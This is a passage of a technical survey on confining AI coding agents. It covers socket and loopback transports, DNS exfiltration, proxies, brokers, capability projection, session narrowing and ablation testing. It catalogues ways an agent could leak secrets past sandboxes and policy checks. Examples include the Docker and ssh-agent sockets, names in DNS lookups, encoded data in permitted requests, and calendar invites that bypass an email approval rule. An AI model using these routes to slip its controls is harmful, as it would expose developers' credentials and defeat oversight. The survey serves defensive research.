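Docker's background service usually runs with administrator rights and takes commands over a Unix-domain socket. A process that can use this socket can ask Docker to start a container with any host directory attached, including the one that contains the SSH key. The kernel identifies the caller correctly, but that does not protect the key if Docker accepts the caller's commands.

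The program ssh-agent raises a similar problem. It holds the developer's SSH key and uses it to sign logins for any program that connects to its socket. If the sandbox hides the key but leaves this socket visible, the AI agent can still log in to the developer's other machines and send data there, even though it can't copy the key. A loopback port that leads to a broker with one narrow function would be much safer than either socket.

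Unix-domain sockets can also pass open files from one process to another, which loopback connections cannot do. A service outside the sandbox can open a file and pass it to a process inside, and the kernel does not repeat the checks it made when the file was opened. A broker can use this to grant access to exactly one file, which is a capability in Hardy's sense, but a carelessly written service could pass in a file that the sandbox was supposed to hide.

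The case against loopback therefore assumes that the same broker is at the other end of each connection.

### Name resolution as a way out

To look up a name, a program sends it to a resolver, which forwards it to a server for that domain. Whoever runs that server receives the full name, including any part the sandboxed program made up. A lookup can therefore carry data to an outsider even if the sandbox blocks every later connection. A name can hold about 250 characters, which is more than enough for a password such as the canary.

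Many Linux distributions run a local DNS resolver at 127.0.0.53, so a rule that permits all loopback traffic also permits DNS lookups. Blocking UDP does not always prevent these lookups, because some resolvers also accept queries over a Unix-domain socket.

A sandbox can avoid the problem by having no resolver. An HTTP proxy receives the site's name as part of the request, so it can check the name and look it up only if the policy allows it. On macOS, Zhao's sandbox blocks the system's resolver service and leaves lookups to the proxy. This works for programs that support a proxy.

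Sandlock looks up each approved name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the address. This prevents DNS rebinding, in which the owner of an approved name later points it at a different address, such as one inside the developer's network. But the policy cannot include wildcards, and a service that changes its address during a long session would presumably become unreachable. A resolver that answers only for approved names would be more flexible and would also help programs that cannot use a proxy.

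### Aegis OS: one proxy behind two transports

Zhao's Aegis OS gives each coding agent a private copy of the project and asks for approval when the agent's changes go back to the original. Each agent also has its own HTTP proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy holds the real API tokens, and the agent gets placeholders. The proxy replaces a placeholder with the real token only if the request's host, method and path match those allowed for that token.

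On macOS, the agent reaches its proxy through loopback. The Seatbelt profile denies all outgoing connections except those to one specific port, so the agent cannot reach other local services. The proxy identifies each agent by the port on which its request arrives, so claiming a different identity in the request has no effect.

This method relies on each of the other agents' profiles naming a different port. A program that runs outside any sandbox has no such profile, so if the proxy makes no further check, the program could connect to it and use the agent's tokens. This adds little risk on a single-user machine, because an unconfined program can usually read the developer's credentials anyway. It would matter more on a machine that several people share.

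On Linux, Aegis OS puts the agent in a private network namespace, which cuts it off from its own proxy as well. A bridge restores that one connection:

1. A relay on the host listens on a Unix-domain socket and forwards what it receives to the agent's proxy.
2. A small program inside the namespace listens on the proxy's usual port, on the private loopback interface, and forwards connections to the socket.
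3. Each connection over the bridge has to present a random token that belongs to that sandbox.

Ordinary tools can therefore use a normal HTTP proxy on loopback without knowing about the bridge. The token is necessary because Zhao's sandbox gives each agent a read-only view of most of the host's file tree, including other agents' sockets. If the agents all run as the same user, checking which user the kernel reports for a caller would not distinguish them. The token would matter less if each agent could see only its own socket.

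The network rule does not cover every way to reach a local service. The macOS sandbox blocks AppleEvents, which let one application control another, but Zhao leaves restrictions on Mach lookups to future work. Programs use these lookups to find system services, and a service might start a program outside the sandbox at the agent's request.

Zhao tested the network boundary with ten attacks. In each, a sandboxed command tried to send a secret's placeholder to an unapproved domain through the proxy and to connect directly to a test server. None succeeded on either operating system. With network confinement switched off, the direct connection worked in all ten.

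The ten attacks used different domain names for the proxy but the same kind of direct connection, so they amount to fewer than ten independent tests. The agent also held only a placeholder instead of the real token, so the direct connections presumably show that traffic could get out, not that a real token leaked. The placeholder would not have protected a canary in the project's .env file.

Zhao describes the test server as local. If it was listening on loopback, the attacks also show that the exact-port rule kept the agent away from another local service, and a rule that permitted all of loopback would have let all ten direct connections through. Zhao did not test that broader rule, so this is the closest the experiment comes to testing the argument against shared loopback.

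### OpenShell and Airlock

OpenShell lets programs open connections in the usual way and then intercepts them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. A small helper inside the sandbox starts the agent and uses seccomp to trap every socket call the agent makes. The helper forwards each call to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which checks the policy, adds any credentials, opens the real connection and relays the data. OpenShell also places an outer barrier around the sandbox that blocks every network path except the channel to the supervisor.

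They call the helper a broker, but it has no special authority, and the supervisor does what "broker" has meant so far.

The trap is mainly a convenience, because it lets programs use the network without proxy settings. It runs beside the agent, so an attacker who has taken over the sandbox may be able to avoid it. The fence should still prevent that attacker from reaching anything except the supervisor. If it does, removing the trap would cut off the agent's network access. The trap would be the only barrier to a leak if the fence were removed.

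OpenShell can also identify the program making a connection, which can't be determined from an address and port alone. NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, which covers an older version, explains that OpenShell gets the path of the program's executable from the kernel, checks which programs started it, and hashes each executable when it is first used. If an executable changes later, OpenShell denies the connection. A policy can then let only git and GitHub's command-line tool reach github.com. However, an agent allowed to run git can use it to publish a file. The same guide warns that the agent can send workspace content and credentials to any host it can reach.

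In the ordinary set-up, the supervisor and the sandbox depend on the same host, so an agent that breaks out into the host could attack both. Airlock moves them into separate virtual machines and uses confidential computing, a hardware feature that protects each machine's memory from the other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has a vsock device and a file-system device, and the supervisor's machine operates both.

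Vsock has numbered ports too, so services in the supervisor's machine could be exposed much as services on loopback are. Airlock avoids this by having the supervisor open the connection to the helper in the agent's machine and set up an encrypted session. The supervisor's machine accepts no connections from the agent's. All the agent's traffic, including DNS lookups, travels over that session as requests that the supervisor checks against the policy. An attacker who controls the agent's entire machine can forge any request but still gets only the connections that the policy allows.

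Running the supervisor in a separate virtual machine probably makes it harder to identify which program opened a connection, because the supervisor cannot inspect the executable file from there. It would have to rely on a report from the agent's machine, where the attacker may control the kernel. A rule that only git may reach github.com would then do little against a compromised runtime. Rules about the destination and the HTTP method would still work, because the supervisor can check those itself.

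Airlock also keeps a log outside the device. It opens a new HTTPS connection only after an append-only ledger has recorded it. DNS lookups and plain HTTP requests go ahead without waiting for the ledger, so if an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine, the last few seconds of those records can be lost. The log helps investigators find a leak through a DNS lookup, but it doesn't prevent one.

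Abdollahi and colleagues base their case for Airlock's security on its design. No commercial processor had the necessary confidential-computing hardware yet, so they checked that their prototype worked on an emulator and measured its speed on a board without that hardware. Short messages over Airlock's vsock were faster than over a Unix-domain socket within one virtual machine, but throughput was 51–70% lower. They expect the lower throughput to have little effect on typical agent tasks. Like Commey's, their guarantees do not cover leaks through permitted services.

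### Sandlock's direct and supervised paths

Sandlock enforces network rules in one of two ways, depending on the policy. If the policy lists only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it in the kernel, which adds no delay to each call. If the policy names a host, includes an HTTP rule, or permits UDP or ICMP, Sandlock sends the relevant calls to its supervisor, which makes the permitted connections itself.

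If a developer writes only "port 443" to allow the approved web service, Sandlock uses the direct path, and the agent can connect to port 443 on any host. Adding the host's name switches Sandlock to the supervised path and restricts the agent to that service's address. The two policies look similar, and the weaker one is also faster and easier to write.

The extra time is small. Wang and Zheng sent 256-byte messages back and forth between two sandboxed programs, and the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. A call to a hosted language model takes at least 100 milliseconds, so the delay would not noticeably slow an agent. It could matter more for a program that exchanges many small messages with a local database.

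For HTTP rules, the supervisor redirects the connection to a local proxy that reads the request. The program can't avoid this proxy by ignoring an environment variable, as it could with proxy settings.

### What a hostname allowlist misses

Most web traffic uses HTTPS. To send an HTTPS request, the program first requests a tunnel from the proxy, giving the name and port of the destination host, which the proxy can check. The program then encrypts its request with a protocol called TLS, and the proxy only relays the encrypted data.

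Many services keep public and private areas on the same host. In Zhao's example, an agent needs a GitHub token for one company's repositories, but the same token and host would also let it publish a file for anyone to read. A hostname allowlist can't distinguish the two requests because they differ in the path, which TLS encrypts.

Wang and Zheng warn that an approved address may also serve endpoints that an attacker controls, since many sites share servers. On some shared servers, the encrypted request can name a different site from the tunnel request, and a proxy that sees only the tunnel request cannot detect the difference.

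The proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to inspect it. It presents its own certificate to the program, and the program must trust the local authority that signed that certificate. Sandlock and Aegis OS need this step before they can apply their finer rules to an ordinary HTTPS tunnel. Programs that accept only particular certificates will stop working. The proxy also handles passwords and private data in readable form, which makes it a more valuable target.

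A broker that makes the request itself doesn't need the local certificate. The agent describes the request, and the broker checks it before encrypting and sending it. Aegis OS has a tool that makes web requests this way. This approach suits requests that the agent writes itself, but git and package managers are built to open their own connections.

Zhao tested the finer rules with ten requests. Four sent a token to an approved host it was not meant for, four used a forbidden path or method on the right host, and two hid a secret in an otherwise permitted request. The proxy refused all ten, but all ten succeeded after Zhao removed the rules for each token and the scan for secrets. Zhao wrote each group of attacks to exercise one component, and acknowledges that this partly explains why the results were so clear-cut.

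A proxy that reads the request can still miss secrets in it. Zhao's scanner checks up to 64 KiB of a request's body for secrets registered with the proxy and for common formats, such as private keys and GitHub tokens. Zhao acknowledges that encoded text and ordinary source code can get through. The canary in .env looks like a plain database password, so the scanner would probably miss it unless the developer had registered it.

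### An experiment that would isolate the transport

No published experiment seems to change only the transport while keeping the broker and the attacks the same. Zhao ran the same attacks against a loopback port on macOS and a Unix-domain socket on Linux, and none succeeded on either, but the operating system and the rest of the sandbox also differed. Abdollahi and colleagues compared the speed of a vsock and a Unix-domain socket.

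*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tested a broker thoroughly but did not test the connection to it. In this system, the agent proposes an action, and a trusted executor carries it out only if it exactly matches an approved request. Ma and Schmid tried 25 attacks, such as changing the recipient after approval or reusing an old approval. The executor rejected all 25 and accepted four legitimate requests. All the attacks went through the normal route to the executor. The paper's proof assumes that an agent has no other way to reach the outside service, and a transport profile has to make that assumption true.

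A suitable experiment could run on one Mac, because changing one rule in a Seatbelt profile can switch the permitted connection between a Unix-domain socket, one loopback port and all of loopback. The broker would listen on a different endpoint each time, but its code and policy, the canary, the file rules and the attacks would stay the same. On Linux, moving from a private namespace to the host's loopback would also remove the namespace, so either change could explain a difference in the results.

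The arguments above predict the following results for a broker that doesn't require a token:

| Attack | Unix-domain socket | Exact loopback port | All of loopback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect directly to a test server on another machine | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send the canary through a local relay with internet access | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Look up a name that contains the canary, using a test resolver on loopback | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
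| Use the agent's broker from a second agent's sandbox, which has the same kind of profile for its own broker | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Use the agent's broker from another user's unconfined program | Blocked by file permissions | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Encode the canary in a request that the broker permits | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If these predictions hold, an exact port is worse than a Unix-domain socket only when an unconfined program calls the broker, and a token could fix that. Opening all of loopback would weaken the boundary much more. The encoded canary should get through in every version, because the attack uses the broker as intended. If any version blocked it, something besides the transport would have changed.

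The oracle, the check that decides whether an attack worked, should use the logs of the test server, relay, resolver and broker. An error message inside the sandbox isn't enough, since the data may already have left. Each version also has to pass a legitimate request through the broker, or a broken connection could look like a successful defence. Zhao's early Linux tests had the opposite error, counting a sandbox as compromised when it had only failed to reach its proxy.

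A separate Linux test could check Landlock's port rule. The policy would permit only the broker's port, and a test server on another machine would listen on the same port number. If Landlock were the only network control, the agent should be able to connect to that server and send it the canary.

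## Limiting the tools and data an agent is given

A canary encoded in a permitted request can pass through any transport profile. To send it, an agent must have read the canary and have a way to post. Capability projection limits the agent's tools and data to what its current task permits, which removes its access to the canary, its ability to post, or both.

### Two projections

*AgentSecBench* describes the idea with two matrices. For a policy $\pi$, $G_\pi$ filters what the agent observes and $P_\pi$ filters what it proposes to do. Both matrices are diagonal, with a one for each item to keep and a zero for each item to delete.

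Suppose the developer asks for a summary of the project's README file. The agent has four possible actions: read a file, write a file, run a program and post to the web. Summarising needs only the first. If injected text persuades the model to propose a post, the proposal is a vector with a one in the fourth place, and the policy turns it into zero:

$$P_\pi a = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

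The deleted part is $(I - P_\pi)a$, which here equals the original proposal. A nonzero entry in this part means a violation has occurred, so the same matrix defines both what to block and what to report.

$G_\pi$ restricts data in the same way. If the agent could observe the README, the source code and the canary, the matrix for this task would keep only the README. The task needs this second matrix because $P_\pi$ permits reading any file, including .env. Another option is to split "read a file" into a separate action for each file, so that each permission names a resource, as Hardy's capabilities do.

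*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes a similar refinement for sending. By default, an agent would not be allowed to send anything, and each permission would specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose. In the running example, the developer might let the agent send test results to the approved web service for a build report, which is much narrower than permission to post. The destination is easy to check and the type of data is somewhat harder. The purpose is probably the hardest, because the same data sent to the same address can serve a good purpose or a bad one.

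*AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that issues capabilities for each task. In one test scenario, it issued the four capabilities the task needed instead of the eight the agent would have had by default, and every legitimate action still worked. A single prepared scenario doesn't show how often real tasks would need a capability the system hadn't issued.

### Testing the projections on two small models

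*AgentSecBench* tested approximations of both matrices on two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. In the tool test, the model could use one tool, and a hostile tool result contained an instruction to use a forbidden one. In the data test, the prompt included another customer's record containing a canary, and an instruction to reveal the canary. Each test used eight attacks on both models, giving 16 runs for each defence.

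| Defence | Runs that proposed the forbidden action | Runs that revealed the canary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| Markers around untrusted text, with a note that it is only data | 11 | 9 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 |
| Removal of the other customer's record | 16 | 0 |
| Removal of forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 |
| All of these together | 0 | 0 |

Removing the record stopped the canary leak and removing the tool names stopped the forbidden action, but neither stopped both, so an agent needs both kinds of projection. Runs with the markers, which are only requests that the model respect a boundary, had three times as many canary leaks as runs with no defence. The test used 16 runs of two very small models, so this increase may not carry over to other models.

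The test setup made the zeros easier to achieve. The oracle searched for an exact string that the projection had already deleted from the prompt, so the model could have output it only by inventing it. The records were also accurately labelled by customer. A third test measured whether the models would obey an instruction hidden in a document, but the undefended models never did, so the test could not show that any defence helped.

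### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

The tool-name defence in this experiment only hid the forbidden tool from the model. It didn't check the model's output, and the experiment counted proposed tool calls without running them. A model could still guess a hidden tool's name or remember it from training. An attacker who has compromised the runtime can call the tool from there, whether or not the model knows about it.

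A refusal comes after the proposal and before the action. Its strength depends on which program refuses:

| Limit | Against injected text | Against a compromised runtime |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt omits the tool | Makes a call less likely | No effect |
| The runtime refuses the call | Blocks it, if every call passes the check | No effect |
| A trusted executor outside the runtime refuses the call | Blocks it, if the executor is the only route | Blocks it, if the executor is the only route |

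The transport profile must make the executor the only route. Ma and Schmid point out that checking a call's arguments is no substitute, because some harmful tools take no arguments.

*AgentSecBench* recommends both hiding and refusing, and gives a bound on the risk when a system combines them:

$$R_{\text{exec}} \le r\,\bigl(q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,\delta\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the forbidden item stays visible to the model, $p_{\text{open}}$ is the probability that the model then proposes the forbidden action, and $\delta$ is the probability that it invents the action without having seen it. The checker misses a forbidden proposal with probability at most $r$. In the tool test without a defence, $q$ was 1 and $p_{\text{open}}$ was about 0.94. A checker that missed one forbidden call in a hundred would have brought the risk of execution below 1%.

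That calculation treats $r$ as a fixed property of the checker. This is reasonable for a checker that compares a tool's name with a short list, where $r$ should be close to zero. It is much less reasonable for one that searches text for secrets. An attacker can look for an encoding that the checker misses and use it every time, which may bring $r$ close to 1.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) assumes that an attacker can manipulate the model in any way, so its design lets the model propose permissions but never grant them. A deterministic checker makes every permission decision before an action takes effect, and it can only narrow what the user authorised. Injected text often tries to persuade an agent that its task has become larger, but under this design that cannot expand the agent's permissions.

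### General tools such as a shell

Fixing a failing test requires running programs, unlike summarising a README, so the policy for that task must set the third entry in the matrix, which permits running a program, to one. A program can read files, write files and post to the web, so this entry allows all three actions even if their own entries are zero. A zero for posting then blocks only the dedicated web tool.

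The projection assumes that each action has its own effects, and a shell breaks that assumption. Li and colleagues found the same problem with Gemini CLI's file tool when the agent wrote the forbidden file through its shell. Permitting only certain commands gives limited protection. If a rule allows only the test runner, the agent can still edit the project's tests and run whatever code it puts in them.

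A fine-grained tool list therefore needs the operating system to confine any program the general tool starts. If the shell runs without a network connection and cannot open the SSH key, the zero for posting is accurate again. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* derives both controls from one policy. An adapter checks each tool call, and the kernel enforces the same permissions as rules on files, programs and network connections. It does this through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small verified programs inside the kernel. Using one policy should keep the two layers consistent, whereas a tool list and a sandbox profile can easily diverge when different people maintain them.

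### Permission manifests for tool servers

Many agents get their tools from separate programs, called servers, that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An agent often starts these servers on the developer's machine, where they inherit the agent's operating-system privileges. A server whose only listed tool is a weather forecast can therefore read the developer's SSH key.

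*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives each server its own permission manifest, modelled on Android app permissions. The manifest is a JSON file with a short English description of the server and a list of the capabilities it needs. The capabilities come from a fixed list of 18, covering files, the surrounding system, networks, devices such as cameras, and a few other resources such as the clipboard. For example, `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` permits reading files, `mcp.ac.system.exec` permits running commands, and `mcp.ac.network.client` permits outgoing connections.

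These entries are general, so they need details before a server can run. In Bühler and colleagues' example, an agent writes documentation using one server for files and another for web pages. The user approves read access to the code directory, write access to the README, and one web address for the web server. If the agent later requests a kind of permission that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the run.

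Each server runs in its own container, which starts with no privileges. AgentBound attaches only the approved directories, passes in only the approved environment variables, and looks up the approved host names to set firewall rules for their addresses. It installs the server's package before those firewall rules take effect. Packages can run code during installation, so an operator who doesn't trust the package should make sure no private directory or secret is available then.

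Writing manifests by hand would be tedious, so a language model drafts them from each server's source code. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts to the developers of 96 popular servers, and those who responded judged 80.9% of them correct without changes. If a draft omits a capability the server needs, the server breaks and somebody will notice, but an unnecessary capability causes no visible problem and may stay for years.

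Each manifest limits only one server, but a leak can pass through several. The file server in the example has no network access and the web server has no files, yet the agent can copy text from one to the other. Bühler and colleagues describe a poisoned tool description that tells the agent to do this. The attack fails because the user restricted the web server to one address. Neither the general entry for outgoing connections nor the separation between the containers would have stopped it.

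Manifests also describe what a server might need for any task. Capability projection in the stricter sense is based on what the current task needs, which can change while the task is running.

### Narrowing a session after a confidential read

Reading a confidential document and sending a message to an outsider may each be harmless, but doing both in one session is a common way for data to leak. A policy that checks each tool call separately will permit both.

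Session narrowing removes permissions from an agent based on what it has already done in the session. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a policy engine that removes the right to send externally for the rest of the session as soon as an agent reads confidential content. Blocking a later external message then requires no special rule, because the agent no longer has the capability to send it.

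The restriction also has to cover sub-agents, or the agent could delegate the sending. In Tallam's design, an agent at the end of a chain of delegations has only the capabilities that every member of the chain had:

$$K^* = \bigcap_{i=0}^{n} K_i$$

$K_i$ is the set of capabilities at step $i$. Adding another agent can only shrink $K^*$ or leave it unchanged. The three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested did not narrow file access in this way.

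A rule must refer to an effect instead of a tool's name. Tallam gives the example of a policy that requires approval for external email. An agent could bypass it by adding an outsider to a meeting, because the calendar would send that person an invitation containing the meeting's details. If the email and calendar tools both require the same capability for sending data externally, one rule covers them. Someone still has to identify the tools that have that effect, and a tool like the calendar could easily be overlooked.

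*AgentCap* uses a simpler version that forbids an agent from holding certain capabilities together. It blocked both forbidden combinations in its test scenario. This approach is easier to check in advance, but unlike session narrowing, it prevents an agent from sending a harmless message before it has read anything private.

Tallam measured a few microseconds per decision in a prototype of the policy engine and left tests with a live agent to future work. The effect on ordinary tasks could be large. In the running example, the failing test loads .env, so the agent might permanently lose access to the approved service within the first minute.

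*APPA* (2026) addresses this problem by moving sensitive reads into a separate branch of the agent's work. The branch starts with its parent's restrictions, so the parent can't escape them by creating a branch. Before the branch reads untrusted data, the parent fixes the form of the answer, such as a date or a choice from a short list. If the branch returns unrestricted text, the parent has to accept the restrictions attached to that text. For example, a branch could read .env and report only whether a setting is present, so the main session would keep its access to the web service.

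An answer in a fixed form can still leak data, but less of it. A yes-or-no answer conveys one bit, so an agent that could open branches freely might recover a password by asking many such questions. Limiting the number of branches would slow this down, much as Lampson proposed limiting covert channels.

Session narrowing also has to track data across sessions. If the agent copies the canary from .env into a source file, it can read that file in a new session without triggering the rule, and so keep its permission to send. To prevent this, the confidential label would have to follow the data into the file. This is difficult once the data has passed through a model, because a value loses its label when it enters the conversation as ordinary text, as *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* notes.

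### SecureClaw's references and exact approvals

A system can preserve the label by keeping the secret out of the conversation. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* wraps each secret in a special data type, and the agent sees only asterisks. A trusted model can summarise a wrapped document, and the summary stays wrapped. *CapSeal* (2026) likewise lets the agent use credentials without receiving their text.

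Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw combines this principle with a trusted executor. Their example is an agent that reads an invoice and sends it to an approver:

1. **Read.** The agent asks for the invoice. A trusted gateway stores the full text and returns a reference ID, such as INV_42, with a short summary that gives the vendor, the amount of $4,200 and the due date.
2. **Plan.** The agent works with the summary and can pass the ID between tools or keep it in memory. It cannot exchange the ID for the invoice.
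3. **Preview.** The agent proposes sending INV_42 to the approver's address. The gateway adds the identity of the caller and the session, and a policy engine approves or denies that exact request.
4. **Commit.** The executor checks the approval, fetches the invoice from storage and sends it.

The reference ID is a random-looking label that points to an entry in the trusted store. It contains no encrypted copy of the invoice, so an attacker who obtains the ID has nothing to decrypt. The store records who may use the ID, in which session, until when, and for which destinations, so a stolen ID is of little use in another agent's session.

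The approval covers one exact request because it includes a fingerprint of that request. The gateway writes all the relevant fields, including the recipient, the caller and the version of the invoice, in a fixed order and computes

$$h = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{Canon}(\rho))$$

where $\rho$ is the request, Canon is the fixed way of writing it down, and $k$ is a key that the agent doesn't have. The executor computes $h$ again from the request it receives. If the agent has changed the recipient since the approval, or if someone has replaced the invoice with a newer version, the fingerprints differ and the executor refuses. It also refuses an approval that is too old or that it has already used.

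Exact approval stops an unauthorised email, but it would not stop an agent from passing an invoice it had read to another agent. Reference IDs reduce that risk by keeping the invoice's full text from both agents, but they do not control which emails are sent. When Ma and Schmid tested the design without each of these protections in turn, leaks between agents returned only when the reference IDs were removed.

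A local policy check took about 15 milliseconds, a small delay next to the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds Ma and Schmid give for a language model call. The effect on completed tasks was larger. On the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking, messaging and travel, the undefended agent completed 68 of 97 and SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL, a stricter system that tracks where each piece of data came from, completed 29. Ma and Schmid adapted CaMeL to the benchmark themselves, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

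### What the summaries release

An agent that saw only reference IDs would have trouble planning, since it could not tell an invoice from a holiday photo. The summaries solve this by deliberately releasing some of the protected content. Fixed rules produce the summaries, so there is no language model for injected text to influence. The rules keep up to eight items from each list or record, cut each piece of text to 512 characters, and replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with temporary labels.

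Ma and Schmid measured the release with 122 pairs of inputs that differed only in one secret. In 35 pairs, the two summaries also differed, so an attacker who saw a summary could tell which of the two secrets the input contained. The temporary labels hid properly formatted email addresses and account numbers every time. Subject lines, people's names and secrets in the first 512 characters of ordinary text leaked every time.

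These rules suit an invoice better than a .env file. A short .env file fits within 512 characters, and a password looks like ordinary text, so such a summary would probably expose the canary to the agent. The gateway should return only details such as type and size for such a file. The design also assumes that the executor is the program that uses the secret, so a reference ID would not help the failing test, which needs the password itself.

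### Harmful use of a permitted tool

SecureClaw reduced successful attacks in AgentDojo from 198 of 629 to 4. In three of the four, the agent took a permitted kind of action but aimed it at a person or account the attacker had chosen. In the fourth, it made a permitted change to the wrong item. In all four, the executor carried out what the policy had approved, but the policy was too general to exclude the attacker's version.

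A more specific policy would have stopped these four attacks, but somebody has to write it before the agent starts work. When a user asks an agent to pay the bills that arrived this week, the bills name the right recipients, but they may also contain text written by an attacker. To list the recipients in the policy, somebody would have to read the bills first, which is most of the task. This is probably why Bühler and colleagues think access control cannot prevent attacks that stay within the permitted actions.

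In the running example, the approved web service may receive some data but should not receive the canary. If the task needs the service and the agent has read .env, both projections will keep what the leak requires. A permission that specifies the type of data would in principle forbid posting the canary to the service, but enforcing it would again depend on a program that can recognise the canary in whatever form the agent sends it.

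Data can also leak through the agent's answer to the user, which is another permitted channel. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks among cooperating agents, 16 of 496 attacked tasks still leaked data under SecureClaw, 15 of them in the final answer. Whether such a leak does harm depends on who reads the answer. A developer loses nothing by seeing their own database password, but a customer should not see another customer's records.

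### Secrets that nobody marked

SecureClaw replaces a value with a reference ID only if the gateway identifies the value as sensitive. Ma and Schmid tested this by deliberately leaving some protected fields unmarked. Protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked tasks when 1% of the fields were unmarked, in 44 when 5% were unmarked, and in 85 when 20% were unmarked.

They also built a detector that uses field names, field types and the task's privacy instructions to select which fields to protect. It found 99.2% of the fields that needed protection, but because each task contained many fields, it found every one in only 879 of 996 tasks. In the other 117, at least one sensitive value would have reached the agent in plain text.

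Marking too many fields as protected did much less harm than marking too few. With up to 20% of the harmless fields wrongly marked, no task leaked a protected value, and the agent still completed about 82% of tasks. A cautious rule based only on the structure of the data also prevented every such leak, and the agent completed 86% of tasks. These results favour protecting any field that is in doubt, at least for records with named fields like those in the benchmark.

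A coding project has fewer named fields. Marking the whole .env file as sensitive is simple because the filename is well known. But copies of its password elsewhere in the project have no label, so a gateway that doesn't recognise them will pass them to the agent as ordinary text.

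## How to test a sandbox by removing one layer at a time

Researchers call a test that removes a layer an ablation, and each version of the system an arm. If a blocked attack succeeds once a layer is gone, that layer was necessary for the attack. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the leak, meaning which data must not reach which recipients.
2. Plant canaries where the secrets are.
3. Run each attack with no defence, to prove that it works.
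4. Run the same attacks against the full system.
5. Remove one layer, keep everything else fixed, and run the attacks again. Restore that layer before removing the next.
6. Remove overlapping layers in pairs.
7. Run legitimate tasks in every arm.

### Evidence of a leak

In the running example, neither secret is allowed to reach an outsider, and .env already holds a canary. The tester replaces the SSH key with a different canary, so that the tester can tell which secret leaked. The tester also runs the servers that stand in for the outsiders, and the oracle searches their logs for the canaries.

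*GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent applications, counts a leak only when the oracle finds the data with a recipient who should not have it. An agent's statement that it has disclosed private data is not enough, because the agent may be wrong.

A plain search will miss a canary that the attack has encoded. If the attack is scripted, the tester knows the encoding and can reverse it. A live model may create its own encoding, so a person may have to read the traffic.

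Some benchmarks count an attack as successful on weaker evidence, such as a call to a particular tool. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited a benchmark where legitimate tasks often needed the same tool as the attack. An agent that ignored the injected text and did its job could therefore count as compromised. A canary in an outsider's log avoids this confusion, as long as it didn't arrive during an earlier trial. Commey therefore resets the workspaces, canaries and service logs before each attack.

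### Checking the attacks with no defence

An attack that fails with no defences in place can't test any layer, so the tester has to fix or drop it before comparing arms. The arm with no defences should run on a disposable machine that holds only fake secrets and can reach only the test servers.

Success in this arm is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the intended attack ran. In the benchmark audited by *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, 39 of 43 attack texts never reached the agent. Those trials ran anyway, using default content left in the shared environment, so the benchmark was mostly repeating one attack. If that default attack had worked against an undefended agent, all 39 trials would have looked valid. Giving each attack a unique marker and checking that the agent received it would catch this error.

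### What it means to remove a layer

The tester has to decide what happens to the requests that the missing layer would have handled. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, show how much this choice can matter. They studied their own gateway, which checks text for injected instructions in several stages and sends borderline cases to a classifier. They switched off the classifier in different ways and counted how many of 25,000 decisions changed:

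| Treatment of borderline cases with the classifier off | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Pass them on as allowed, subject to a later check | 674 |
| Leave them without a verdict, which usually means blocking them | 135 |
| Treat them as malicious, as the gateway does when the classifier is unavailable | 12 |

All three rows describe removing the same classifier. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also surveyed 19 layered defences against prompt injection. Sixteen of these were tested by removing or isolating their parts, but only one of those evaluations fully stated what happened to the inputs when a part was removed.

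You can also leave the stage in place and fix its answer. Making the classifier always answer "malicious" and then always answer "benign" gave different results on 152 decisions. No classifier in that position, however accurate, could have changed more than those 152.

The tester can use the same method on a broker by keeping it running but making it approve every request, which removes the check and leaves the route open. If the tester shuts the broker down instead, the agent loses its only connection and every attack through it fails, which makes the broker look unnecessary.

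### Keeping everything else fixed

Small details of a run can change the outcome as much as a defence does. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, reran a benchmark of 400 attacks on seven agents and changed only the hash seed, a number that affects the order in which Python lists some items. For each agent, runs with the same seed gave identical results. Changing the seed reversed up to 17% of an agent's outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so its overall success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points.

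The seed affected the results by changing the order in which the model saw its tools. For three of the agents, reversing a sorted tool list changed the success rate by up to 19 points. An ablation with a live model therefore has to fix the seed and the tool order as well as the model, the prompt and the task.

It also helps to run all the arms of the test in the same data collection. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested a defence that blocked one way for an agent to recall a malicious instruction from memory. The defended and undefended runs came from different data collections, so the paper cautions that the size of the reduction is not calibrated.

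### Five outcomes for a trial

Counting only successes and failures would put very different events in the same group. A trial needs five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence | Information about the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The canary is in an outsider's log | The layers in this arm did not stop the attack |
| Blocked | A layer denied the request, and no canary reached an outsider | The layers in this arm stopped the attack |
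| Held for review | The request is waiting for a person's approval | The result depends on that person |
| Refused by the model | The model declined and made no harmful request | None |
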